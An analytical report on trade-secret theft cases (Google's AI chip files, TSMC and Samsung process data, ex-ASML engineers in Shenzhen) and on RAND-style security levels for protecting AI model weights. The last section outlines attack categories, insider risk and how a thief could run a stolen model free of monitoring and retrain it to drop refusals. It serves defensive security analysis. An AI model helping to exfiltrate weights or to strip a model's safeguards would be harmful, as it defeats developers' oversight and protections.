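Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), drawing on Reuters, gave the same prison term but a fine of $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

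On 19 October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two MiraclePlus funds and a partnership owned by one of the funds. It did not sanction Rongshu. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the act requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

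This standard is much easier to meet than a criminal court's. The State Department does not have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, and a company can qualify by benefiting from a theft that someone else committed. The department also does not have to show any benefit to a foreign government, so the sanctions do not contradict Ding's acquittal.

MiraclePlus is still an awkward target for sanctions. Prosecutors had alleged that Ding deceived the incubator to get into its programme, and they offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secret documents to anyone. MiraclePlus owned 7% of a company that advertised Google's technology, which may be the benefit the department meant. The sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, since an established investor has more use for American money than a startup that had barely begun.

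### What the files were worth to a rival

Prosecutors' experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build. Steve Novak, an expert for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

Both could be right, since the value of a stolen design depends on the experience of the team that gets it. It also depends on the category. A rival with the TPU specifications would still have to get a chip made, whereas it might use Google's methods to connect GPUs it had bought. Zhisuan had only a handful of employees. The buyers best able to use such files were probably large Chinese cloud companies with their own data centres and engineers.

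Nobody is known to have built anything from the files. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers cited the judge's finding that he never used them to build a product and seemed unable to get his startup going. The closest thing to a disclosure in the trial evidence was a demonstration video Ding made for MiraclePlus. Prosecutors alleged that in it he explained Google's technology as if it were his own. An incubator executive watched the video, but a product demonstration contains far less detail than thousands of pages of specifications.

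The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* argues that the material is "still gone" whichever law applies. The trial produced no evidence that a competitor has it, so the claim is too strong if that is what it means. But Ding had the files in an online account for more than a year and spent months of that time in China. The FBI seized his devices and searched his accounts, but that could not rule out other copies.

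### Heavier penalties

If stolen information is so hard to recover, punishment has to work by deterring future thefts. A sentence of less than a year may seem an acceptable risk to an engineer who hopes to raise millions of dollars. Prosecutors made a similar case for deterrence in the US Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memo* (2020), where they sought 27 months for Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer. The judge gave him 18 months, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

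Basing the sentence on the owner's loss can also favour a thief whom the police happen to stop early. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. But the FBI reached his house only a day before his flight. If he had boarded it, he would probably have been out of reach of American courts, with the files and time to use them.

The argument against longer prison sentences is that they deter only people who expect to be caught. Ding copied documents for almost a year without anyone at Google questioning him. He did know he was taking a risk. In the autumn of 2023, he wrote to an employee that he would not dare return to the United States for some time, but he returned anyway. Searching his upload history during the December interview would have done more to stop him than adding five years to the maximum sentence.

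It would also be unfair to punish Ding as if he had built a rival supercomputer, because he did not build one. Sentences in other cases vary widely. Peter Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, consulted stolen secrets while working for a Chinese startup and received eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Chenguang Gong, who took technology for detecting missile launches, received 46 months, the US Department of Justice announced. The military use of what Gong took may explain much of the difference. Taiwan's courts have given heavier sentences for stealing chipmaking secrets.

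### Suspicion of Chinese-born researchers

Tougher enforcement also risks catching innocent people. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage that also led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Prosecutors accused one of them, Anming Hu, of hiding Chinese ties from the space agency NASA. After the jury failed to agree, a judge acquitted him in 2021, finding no evidence that he had meant to deceive NASA, as Times Higher Education reported in *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. According to the American Institute of Physics, critics of the programme said prosecutors had aggressively charged people who had, at worst, made minor administrative mistakes.

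Ding's case is different because the theft charges rested on what he copied and the lies he told about it. Prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed was no crime. But in April 2025, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have brought the case if it had involved another country. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

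American prosecutors do pursue engineers with no link to China. Levandowski is one example, and The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes another, in which a man who conspired to steal chip design data was sentenced to time served. The concern is stronger for economic espionage. To prove that charge against Ding, prosecutors relied on his pitches to state-owned companies and his application to a Shanghai talent programme. Many founders of technology companies in China lawfully do the same, so these dealings are weak evidence of theft.

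Broad suspicion would also hurt AI developers, because many leading researchers studied in China. It would not have helped Google much either. Thousands of its employees could have fit a profile based on origin, but very few can have uploaded hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while working for another company.

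## Chipmaking know-how: documents from TSMC and Samsung, engineers from ASML

The files that Linwei Ding copied from Google described computers built around AI chips. Making the chips takes different knowledge, which very few companies have. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors Nvidia and other firms design. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make the advanced memory chips those processors need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. A country that cannot buy from these companies or copy them has to train its models on fewer or slower chips.

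In 2025, cases involving TSMC, Samsung and ASML became public. Someone had photographed TSMC's files on a screen, a researcher had allegedly copied Samsung's process into a notebook, and a Chinese laboratory had hired retired ASML engineers.

### Recipe and practice

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For a typical layer, its machines deposit a material, print a pattern on it with light (lithography) and remove the unwanted parts (etching). Samsung's process for one generation of memory chips has hundreds of steps, from the first patterns to the wiring and final tests, according to TechSpot. Each step has settings, such as a temperature, a gas mixture and a duration. The chipmaker has to record this recipe, a form of codified knowledge, because its machines must repeat it exactly on every wafer.

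Having the recipe does not guarantee working chips. Small faults accumulate over hundreds of steps, so a process that is nearly right can still be commercially useless. Suppose a process has 600 steps and each one independently ruins 1 chip in 1,000. The yield (the share of chips that work) is then 0.999^600, or about 55%. If each step ruins 1 chip in 100, the yield is only 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. Real faults are less evenly spread than in this example.

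Engineers raise the yield by finding which of the hundreds of steps is causing a fault. The best settings also depend on the machines, the chemicals and the building, so a recipe that works in South Korea may produce mostly scrap in China until someone adjusts it. Some of what engineers learn this way goes into test records, which are as easy to copy as the recipe, and the rest is tacit knowledge.

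### Photographs of TSMC's files

Chen Li-ming was a yield engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local subsidiary of Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. TSMC was already a customer. Taipei Times (2026) reported that Chen wanted to help his new employer supply more of the machines for TSMC's most advanced processes, especially etching machines for the new "2-nanometre" generation of chips.

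From August 2023, he repeatedly asked two former colleagues, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. A third employee, Chen Wei-chieh, photographed other files between May 2024 and June 2025 and sent him the images. According to Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社), in *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), Chen Wei-chieh had no permission to use the database and used an unsuspecting colleague's login to get in.

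The photographs showed parts of the 2-nanometre process, including test results and data on how etching machines performed. TSMC did not start volume production of these chips until the last quarter of 2025, so Chen Li-ming saw a process that TSMC's engineers were still tuning. *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026) adds that Chen Wei-chieh had also opened files on the later 14-angstrom (1.4-nanometre) generation.

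Tokyo Electron's engineers already understood etching and could have learned from these images how well their machines met TSMC's needs. The company does not compete with TSMC in making chips, and it could not have used the images to start a rival factory. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Lai and Chan, 2026) reports that the judge found Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron Taiwan and the parent company in Japan. Nobody has shown that either company built a better machine as a result. TSMC was still at risk because equipment makers also sell to its competitors, which could benefit from a setting learned at TSMC if they bought an improved machine that used it.

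Photographing a screen moves no file, so software that looks for suspicious uploads, like Google's, would not have detected it. TSMC also monitored how employees read documents. *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* (Chang 章, 2026), a law journal article by a former official at Taiwan's intellectual property office, draws on press reports to describe the system. The system recorded who opened which document, when, from where and for how long, and raised an alert when someone's behaviour looked abnormal. One such sign was turning pages at a steady rhythm, as a person does when photographing them one by one. TSMC investigated and went to prosecutors on 8 July 2025.

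By then almost two years had passed since Chen's first request. The monitoring also does not seem to have led TSMC to Chen Wei-chieh. Prosecutors found TSMC's secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage while checking what precautions the company had taken, and Chen Li-ming then identified Chen Wei-chieh as the second source. The logs were more useful after the fact, as they were at Google. In March 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026) extended the two men's detention and listed TSMC's account and monitoring records among the evidence. It noted that Chen Wei-chieh had replaced his phone and work computer soon after learning of the investigation.

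### Taiwan's law on core technologies

Until 2013, stealing a trade secret in Taiwan could lead to a civil claim but was not a crime under the Trade Secrets Act. In 2022 the legislature amended the National Security Act to protect "national core key technologies". The amendment took effect in December 2023, when the government published its first list of these technologies. Item 19 covers methods of making chips below 14 nanometres, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment.

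As Chang explains, Taiwan now has four levels of offence:

| Offence | Which secrets | What prosecutors must show about the purpose | Must the owner complain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret offence | Any | Unlawful gain, or harm to the owner | Yes |
| Trade secret offence with use abroad | Any | The same, plus intended use outside Taiwan | No |
| Core technology offence with use abroad | Core technologies | Intended use outside Taiwan | No |
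| Economic espionage | Core technologies | Acting for a foreign state or hostile force, or a body it controls | No |

Prosecutors used the third level against Chen Li-ming. American law has no close equivalent. The espionage case against Ding failed on the question of whether he intended to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors in Taiwan had to prove only that Chen meant the technology to be used abroad, and use by a Japanese equipment maker was enough. A salesman trying to do well at his job could therefore be prosecuted as a threat to national security.

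Taiwanese companies had asked for all these offences to require a complaint from the owner, which would let a company spare minor participants in return for evidence against the organisers. The government refused because it did not want a company to decide whether to defend a national interest. TSMC still had a say in the case of another employee, surnamed Liao, who had also let Chen take photographs. Prosecutors found no intention to use the secrets abroad, which left only the lowest offence. That offence requires a complaint, and TSMC chose not to make one. Chang thinks Liao had probably cooperated with the investigation.

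On 27 April 2026, the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Prosecutors had sought nine years for Wu and seven for Ko, but both had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. Chen Wei-chieh had neither fully confessed nor been forgiven. Wu and Ko did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the other two men's appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

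Tokyo Electron Taiwan also faced punishment, because an employer is liable for such crimes unless it did its utmost to prevent them. Prosecutors said the company had only general rules and warnings. They asked for fines of NT$120 million in one indictment and, according to Focus Taiwan's *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* (2026), NT$25 million in another. The court fined the company NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. This was the first conviction of a company under the amended act. TaiwanPlus' *Tokyo Electron Taiwan Won't Appeal TSMC Trade Secrets Ruling* reported that the company accepted the ruling. The court also gave a Tokyo Electron Taiwan employee, Lu Yi-yin, a suspended sentence for deleting images that Chen had taken.

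The court did not find that Tokyo Electron had organised the theft. The fine is small for a company of its size, and the risk of losing TSMC as a customer probably mattered more. Tokyo Electron's senior managers travelled to Taiwan to meet their TSMC counterparts, and the group replaced the subsidiary's chairman, president and a vice-president.

Taiwanese politicians had designed these laws mainly to stop theft by China, yet the first people convicted of taking core technology had passed it to a Japanese supplier. A case with an alleged Chinese connection followed on 20 July 2026, when prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing confidential technology to transfer it to China, according to Charlene Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*. One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21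 confidential documents. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reports that the case involves a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials and arose from an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to the Chinese military. These are accusations, and an intention to transfer documents does not show that a Chinese chipmaker received them.

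### Samsung's memory process and CXMT

South Korean prosecutors describe a theft that went much further, in which technology for making DRAM, the main type of working memory in computers, made its way from a notebook to a working factory. Manufacturers also stack DRAM chips to make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI processors busy.

On 23 December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul announced that they had indicted ten people who had worked on DRAM for the Chinese company ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). Five were in custody, including a former Samsung executive who had overseen development at CXMT. Prosecutors charged them under South Korea's industrial technology protection act, which makes it a crime to leak "state-designated core technology" abroad. The state decides which technologies count, as it does in Taiwan. The following account comes from the prosecutors,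 not from a court's findings.

CXMT started in May 2016 with money from a Chinese local government. Only Samsung was then mass-producing "10-nanometre-class" DRAM, an industry label that includes the 18-nanometre chips in this case. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the process. CXMT hired a former Samsung department head to lead its own development, according to SamMobile (2025), and began recruiting other Samsung staff. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT paid the accused three to five times their old salaries.

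A Samsung researcher who was about to join CXMT copied hundreds of process steps into a notebook by hand. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*, a news report on the indictment, describes the notes as detailed recipes covering equipment specifications, step order and ways to improve yield. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* gives a count of 600 steps on 12 pages, though other reports say only "hundreds". The researcher gave the notebook to CXMT's head of development, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. Interpol has issued a notice for the researcher.

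Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology* reports that CXMT's engineers then kept modifying and testing the technology to make it work in Chinese facilities. In June 2020, CXMT also obtained SK Hynix DRAM technology through a subcontractor. It began mass production in 2023, becoming the first company in China and the fourth in the world to make this class of memory.

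Prosecutors compared CXMT's materials with Samsung's and found a 98.2% match. If the comparison is sound, it is strong evidence of copying, but it does not measure how much effort the copying saved. CXMT took seven years from its founding to reach mass production, longer than Samsung had taken to invent the process. Much of that time must have gone into building a factory and training a workforce, which Samsung already had. Even so, CXMT did not produce working memory quickly, even with a recipe that insiders had both written and read.

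The prosecutors' estimate of the damage is weaker. They calculate from changes in market share that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. This attributes CXMT's gains to the theft, but a company with generous state funding and well-paid foreign engineers would probably have won some customers eventually even without the stolen process. Prosecutors also believe the process gave CXMT the basis for developing high-bandwidth memory, which could matter more for AI than the lost sales.

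No defence worked in time. Restrictions on copying files are of little use against a person who reads a screen and writes in a notebook. South Korea's indictments came in December 2025, about nine years after the recruitment began and two years after CXMT started making the chips. Prison sentences might discourage other engineers, but they would not stop CXMT's production.

### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

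Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest patterns on today's most advanced chips. Lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning it into a plasma at about 200,000°C that emits EUV light. Mirrors that take months to make focus the light. The most advanced models weigh 180 tons, and the machines cost around $250 million each. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines did not appear until 2019.

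Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers at a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025 by reverse engineering ASML's technology. The main sources were two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. Reuters checked parts of their account against patent filings, auction listings and government recruitment policies, but these records cannot confirm that the machine works.

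The project particularly sought recently retired ASML engineers who had been born in China, because they knew the technology well and had fewer professional constraints. A Chinese programme to recruit semiconductor experts from abroad offered signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) and help with buying a home. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. At the laboratory he recognised former colleagues, who were also using aliases. The sources said reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

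Physical parts supplied some of the information that documents might otherwise have provided. The project took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. According to the sources, it also used export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates took lithography parts apart and reassembled them while a camera filmed each desk, and they earned a bonus when they succeeded. The films would let the project keep a record of unwritten manual skills and use it to train people who had never worked at ASML.

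The project also protected its own secrets. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the work, kept teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Some staff slept at their workplace during the week and had limited access to their phones.

The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It was many times larger than ASML's machine, because attempts to build one of the same size had failed. Its greatest weakness was the optics. ASML buys its mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, and the Chinese researchers struggled to get comparable ones. An optics institute in Changchun had found a way to bring the light into the machine's optical system, but its method still needed much refinement. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

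On 28 July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, that the project's EUV prototype was still years away from production. China had made more progress with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had started producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns through a layer of water. The Information, a technology news site, expected about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with CXMT among the customers. The machines needed further testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of production runs.

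### What the EUV sales ban delayed

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and ASML says it has never sold one there. The ban has clearly delayed Chinese chipmakers. ASML's customers have had EUV chips since 2019, so if China makes its first between 2028 and 2030, it will be 9 to 11 years behind, and further behind in mass production. Reuters' sources with inside knowledge of the Chinese project agreed that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

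Not all of that gap is due to the ban. Without it, Chinese chipmakers would still have needed time to learn to use the machines, and some could not have afforded any. They can also partly make up for the missing machines by using DUV machines to expose the same layer several times, which produces finer patterns. This raises costs and lowers yield, because it adds steps and each one is another chance to ruin a chip. The ban is better understood as making advanced Chinese chips more expensive to produce than as completely preventing their production.

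Critics of such bans argue that they push the target country to develop its own technology. The timing fits that argument, since China's recruitment drive for foreign chip experts began in 2019, a year after the US pressed the Netherlands. The Shenzhen project is part of a six-year programme that began at about the same time. A ban also guarantees customers for a poor domestic machine, because Chinese chipmakers cannot buy a good one.

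DUV machines provide a rough test of this argument. The Netherlands restricts only some of them, and Chinese customers still buy so many that China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. Yet China has developed its own DUV machines, which suggests Beijing would have pursued EUV under a looser policy too, perhaps with less urgency. One of Reuters' sources said the goal was to remove the United States from China's supply chains entirely, which partial access to American or Dutch equipment would not achieve. The comparison is imperfect because the threat of wider restrictions also gives China a reason to develop DUV machines.

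The sales ban probably changed the methods China used. If ASML had sold EUV machines there, engineers could have taken one apart. Because China had no complete machine to study, people who had worked on one became much more valuable. The ban did not cover what they knew or the old parts on the second-hand market. The Netherlands is in much the same position as Britain between 1824 and 1843, when Britain restricted the export of machines but let mechanics emigrate.

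### Restraining people who leave

ASML restricts EUV information to selected employees and binds them to confidentiality, but it cannot decide where they work after they leave. European privacy law also limits how closely it can track them. In 2019, ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to operate in Beijing with Chinese government support. The Dutch government is developing rules on screening staff at research institutions, which may keep some people away from sensitive technology but will not affect engineers who already know it.

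Taiwanese employers can go further and forbid an employee who knew their secrets to join a competitor for up to two years, if they pay compensation of at least half the person's former salary. TSMC used such an agreement with a purchasing manager who left in July 2016, and paid him 18 months of compensation in advance. By December, less than five months after leaving, he was working for the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. TSMC sued for the money and damages, and the court held that the agreement was valid.

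Courts can occasionally extend the period. Another TSMC manager, a senior research director, left in 2009 and joined Samsung soon after his two-year restriction ended. TSMC argued that he could not do the job without revealing what he knew, and a court barred him from managing research at Samsung until the end of 2015. Chang writes that no other Taiwanese case has gone that far. TSMC's argument is awkward because accepting it means punishing a person for being experienced, whether or not he has taken anything.

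TSMC sued a former senior vice-president in November 2025 after he joined Intel, an American competitor. TSMC says that when he retired in July, he said he was going to an academic institution. Prosecutors opened an investigation after reports that he had left with boxes of his own notes. Chang argues that if the executive took TSMC's 2-nanometre technology to Intel and used it there, he could be guilty of economic espionage, because the US government owns about 10% of Intel. No court has accepted that reading, and it would be a surprising use of a law aimed at China.

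### Documents and people

The three recipients started with different knowledge, which explains much of the difference in what they needed:

| | Tokyo Electron | CXMT | Shenzhen EUV project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written material | Photographs of process and test data | Handwritten process recipe, as alleged | None reported, but old parts to dismantle |
| People | One former TSMC yield engineer | Former Samsung managers and engineers | Retired ASML engineers |
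| Existing expertise | World-class equipment business | New company with state funding | Research institutes and Huawei |
| Known result | No improved machine | Mass production in 2023 | EUV light, but no chips by mid-2026 |

Tokyo Electron stood to gain the most from documents alone because it already had the expertise to use them. Chen's experience probably still helped, since a former yield engineer would know which test results to ask for.

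CXMT's people and documents were useful mainly in combination. A notebook of a few pages can describe a process of hundreds of steps only if the reader already knows the machines and the purpose of each step, as CXMT's head of development did, having come from Samsung. Hiring Samsung's staff was evidently not enough either, because engineers are good at explaining why a step matters but much worse at remembering every temperature and duration. The researcher who wrote the notebook was already on his way to CXMT, and he would not have needed to write down hundreds of exact settings if he could have remembered them.

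The Shenzhen project depended most heavily on people, and its difficulties show the limits of hiring from a single company. ASML's engineers know how the machine fits together, but Zeiss makes and polishes the mirrors, and the project is not known to have recruited Zeiss staff. ASML and Zeiss divided the work for commercial reasons, but the division also meant that no ASML employee could take to China all the knowledge needed to build the machine.

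## Security levels for model weights

An AI developer's weights are a single set of files that holds the whole result of a training run, and a copy works as well as the original. The knowledge behind an EUV machine, by contrast, is divided among several firms.

A developer cannot keep its model weights locked away, because it needs them to serve customers. It has to load them onto many machines, often in several data centres, and those machines have to answer requests from the internet. Its researchers also need the weights for experiments, and some customers want to run a model on their own computers. Each use creates another place from which someone could copy the weights.

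### What a thief would gain and still lack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the source of the security levels that AI companies and governments now refer to. It also compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that period cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that rate, a thief with the weights could have generated at least 15.6 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4 (78,000,000 ÷ 0.005 × 1,000).

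Besides chips, the thief would need the model's architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights. The thief would also need software that splits the model among many chips and handles requests. Free software for open-weight models would give a competent team a start, though matching the developer's speed and cost would take work. The thief could use the model without the developer's monitoring and could retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

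A stolen model loses value with every new release if the thief can't build the next one. That matters less if the stolen model can do AI research itself. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the most advanced models to be increasingly valuable for speeding up their developer's own research, more than for serving customers. Someone who stole such a model could use it to do much of the work of a research staff, and would mainly be short of chips.

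### Known leaks

In 2024, RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about two weeks anyone could download the weights from the internet. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

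Neither leak required a break-in, because both companies had already given the files to outsiders. Meta probably lost little commercially, since it published the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months later. But when a company shares weights it wants to keep secret, they are only as secure as the least careful recipient keeps them.

No one is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading closed model from its developer's own servers. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Stolen weights would also be easier to hide than a stolen chipmaking process. CXMT had to sell memory chips to profit from Samsung's technology, but an intelligence agency could run a stolen model on its own computers for years without showing anyone the results.

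### RAND's scales of attackers and defences

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. They identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at a model's weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance through a less secure copy of the files. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems; eavesdropping and other ways into isolated networks; physical entry; tampering through suppliers; and bribing or otherwise pressuring people, or planting a spy among job applicants.

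The researchers then defined five classes of attack by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the money, people, skill and existing access behind an operation. Thiergart and colleagues compare an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe what it takes to stop each class:

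| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls and logs, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
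| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encrypted computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | OC5: the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

To assign a defence to a level, the researchers asked experts to rate how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with a given method, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They generally assigned the defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company could leave those eight aside if it were worried only about criminals and not about states.

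Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files, would belong to OC3. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 and still lose its weights to an engineer with a valid password. Better software security can't make up for that gap, because an insider does not need to break the software.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. There is no public record of states stealing weights, so nobody can check these opinions against experience. RAND is also more cautious about the top level,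 saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

### What SL5 would require

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable with the technology then available. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from leading AI companies. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers only the preparations that take years, such as constructing buildings, developing chips and setting up a system for vetting staff.

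Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the machines that read the weights directly. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would limit how much data could leave, so larger transfers would require encrypted drives. Elsewhere on the isolated network, researchers could test new code more freely, and AI systems could run experiments of their own design.

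The buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They would have shielding against radio emissions, no ordinary windows, and double doors that stop anyone from following an employee inside. Staff could not bring in phones or other wireless devices. At least two people with the highest level of clearance would always have to be present, and one of them would escort anyone with a lower clearance.

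Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate how much productivity a company would lose under their rules, but the rules suggest where the losses would occur. Many researchers now write and test code interactively, which they could not do in an enclave. The company might have to stop training a model across several sites, because machines at different sites normally exchange updates constantly. The draft tentatively suggests carrying the updates between sites on drives once a day instead. New data from outside would wait in quarantine while the company screened it for hidden attacks, though no known screening method is reliable against a skilled attacker.

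The draft also calls for AI chips that can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer they sit in. No such chips exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and Nvidia's security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so a company that asks for them only after a model becomes dangerous will be too late.

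### Where companies would need the government

A company can vet applicants by asking them to complete a form modelled on the one for government security clearances and by interviewing their references, but it can use only sources that are legally open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that such vetting is enough against foreign intelligence services, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely companies can monitor their staff. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens, which is a serious gap because the field recruits many researchers from abroad.

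Governments also have better equipment. American agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those on the open market and have some chips made by trusted suppliers. The draft would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, though Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much such a certificate would be worth.

Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind the RAND levels, wants the government to do much more. His paper *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies. American intelligence agencies would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with methods that commercial testers cannot match. Nevo expects full-scale facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

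That is far more than the $1 billion budget of an OC5 attacker. But the comparison exaggerates the cost of security, because much of the money would presumably pay for chips, power and buildings that a developer needs anyway. Nevo does not give the extra cost of making such a site secure, which would be a more useful figure.

### What AI companies have promised

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that link security measures to what a model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced protections aimed at criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. These protections did not cover the most sophisticated insiders or targeted attacks by the most capable states. In RAND's terms, Anthropic was aiming for close to SL3.

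Nevo criticised the other two companies' policies as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. An insider like Ding could defeat SL2, so DeepMind's plan looked weak for a model it considered that dangerous.

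OpenAI's policy defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for example, it can attack well-defended targets by new methods when given only a general instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model, Astra, and that it had strengthened its security controls accordingly. This assurance would be easier to judge if OpenAI named the class of attacker that the controls should stop.

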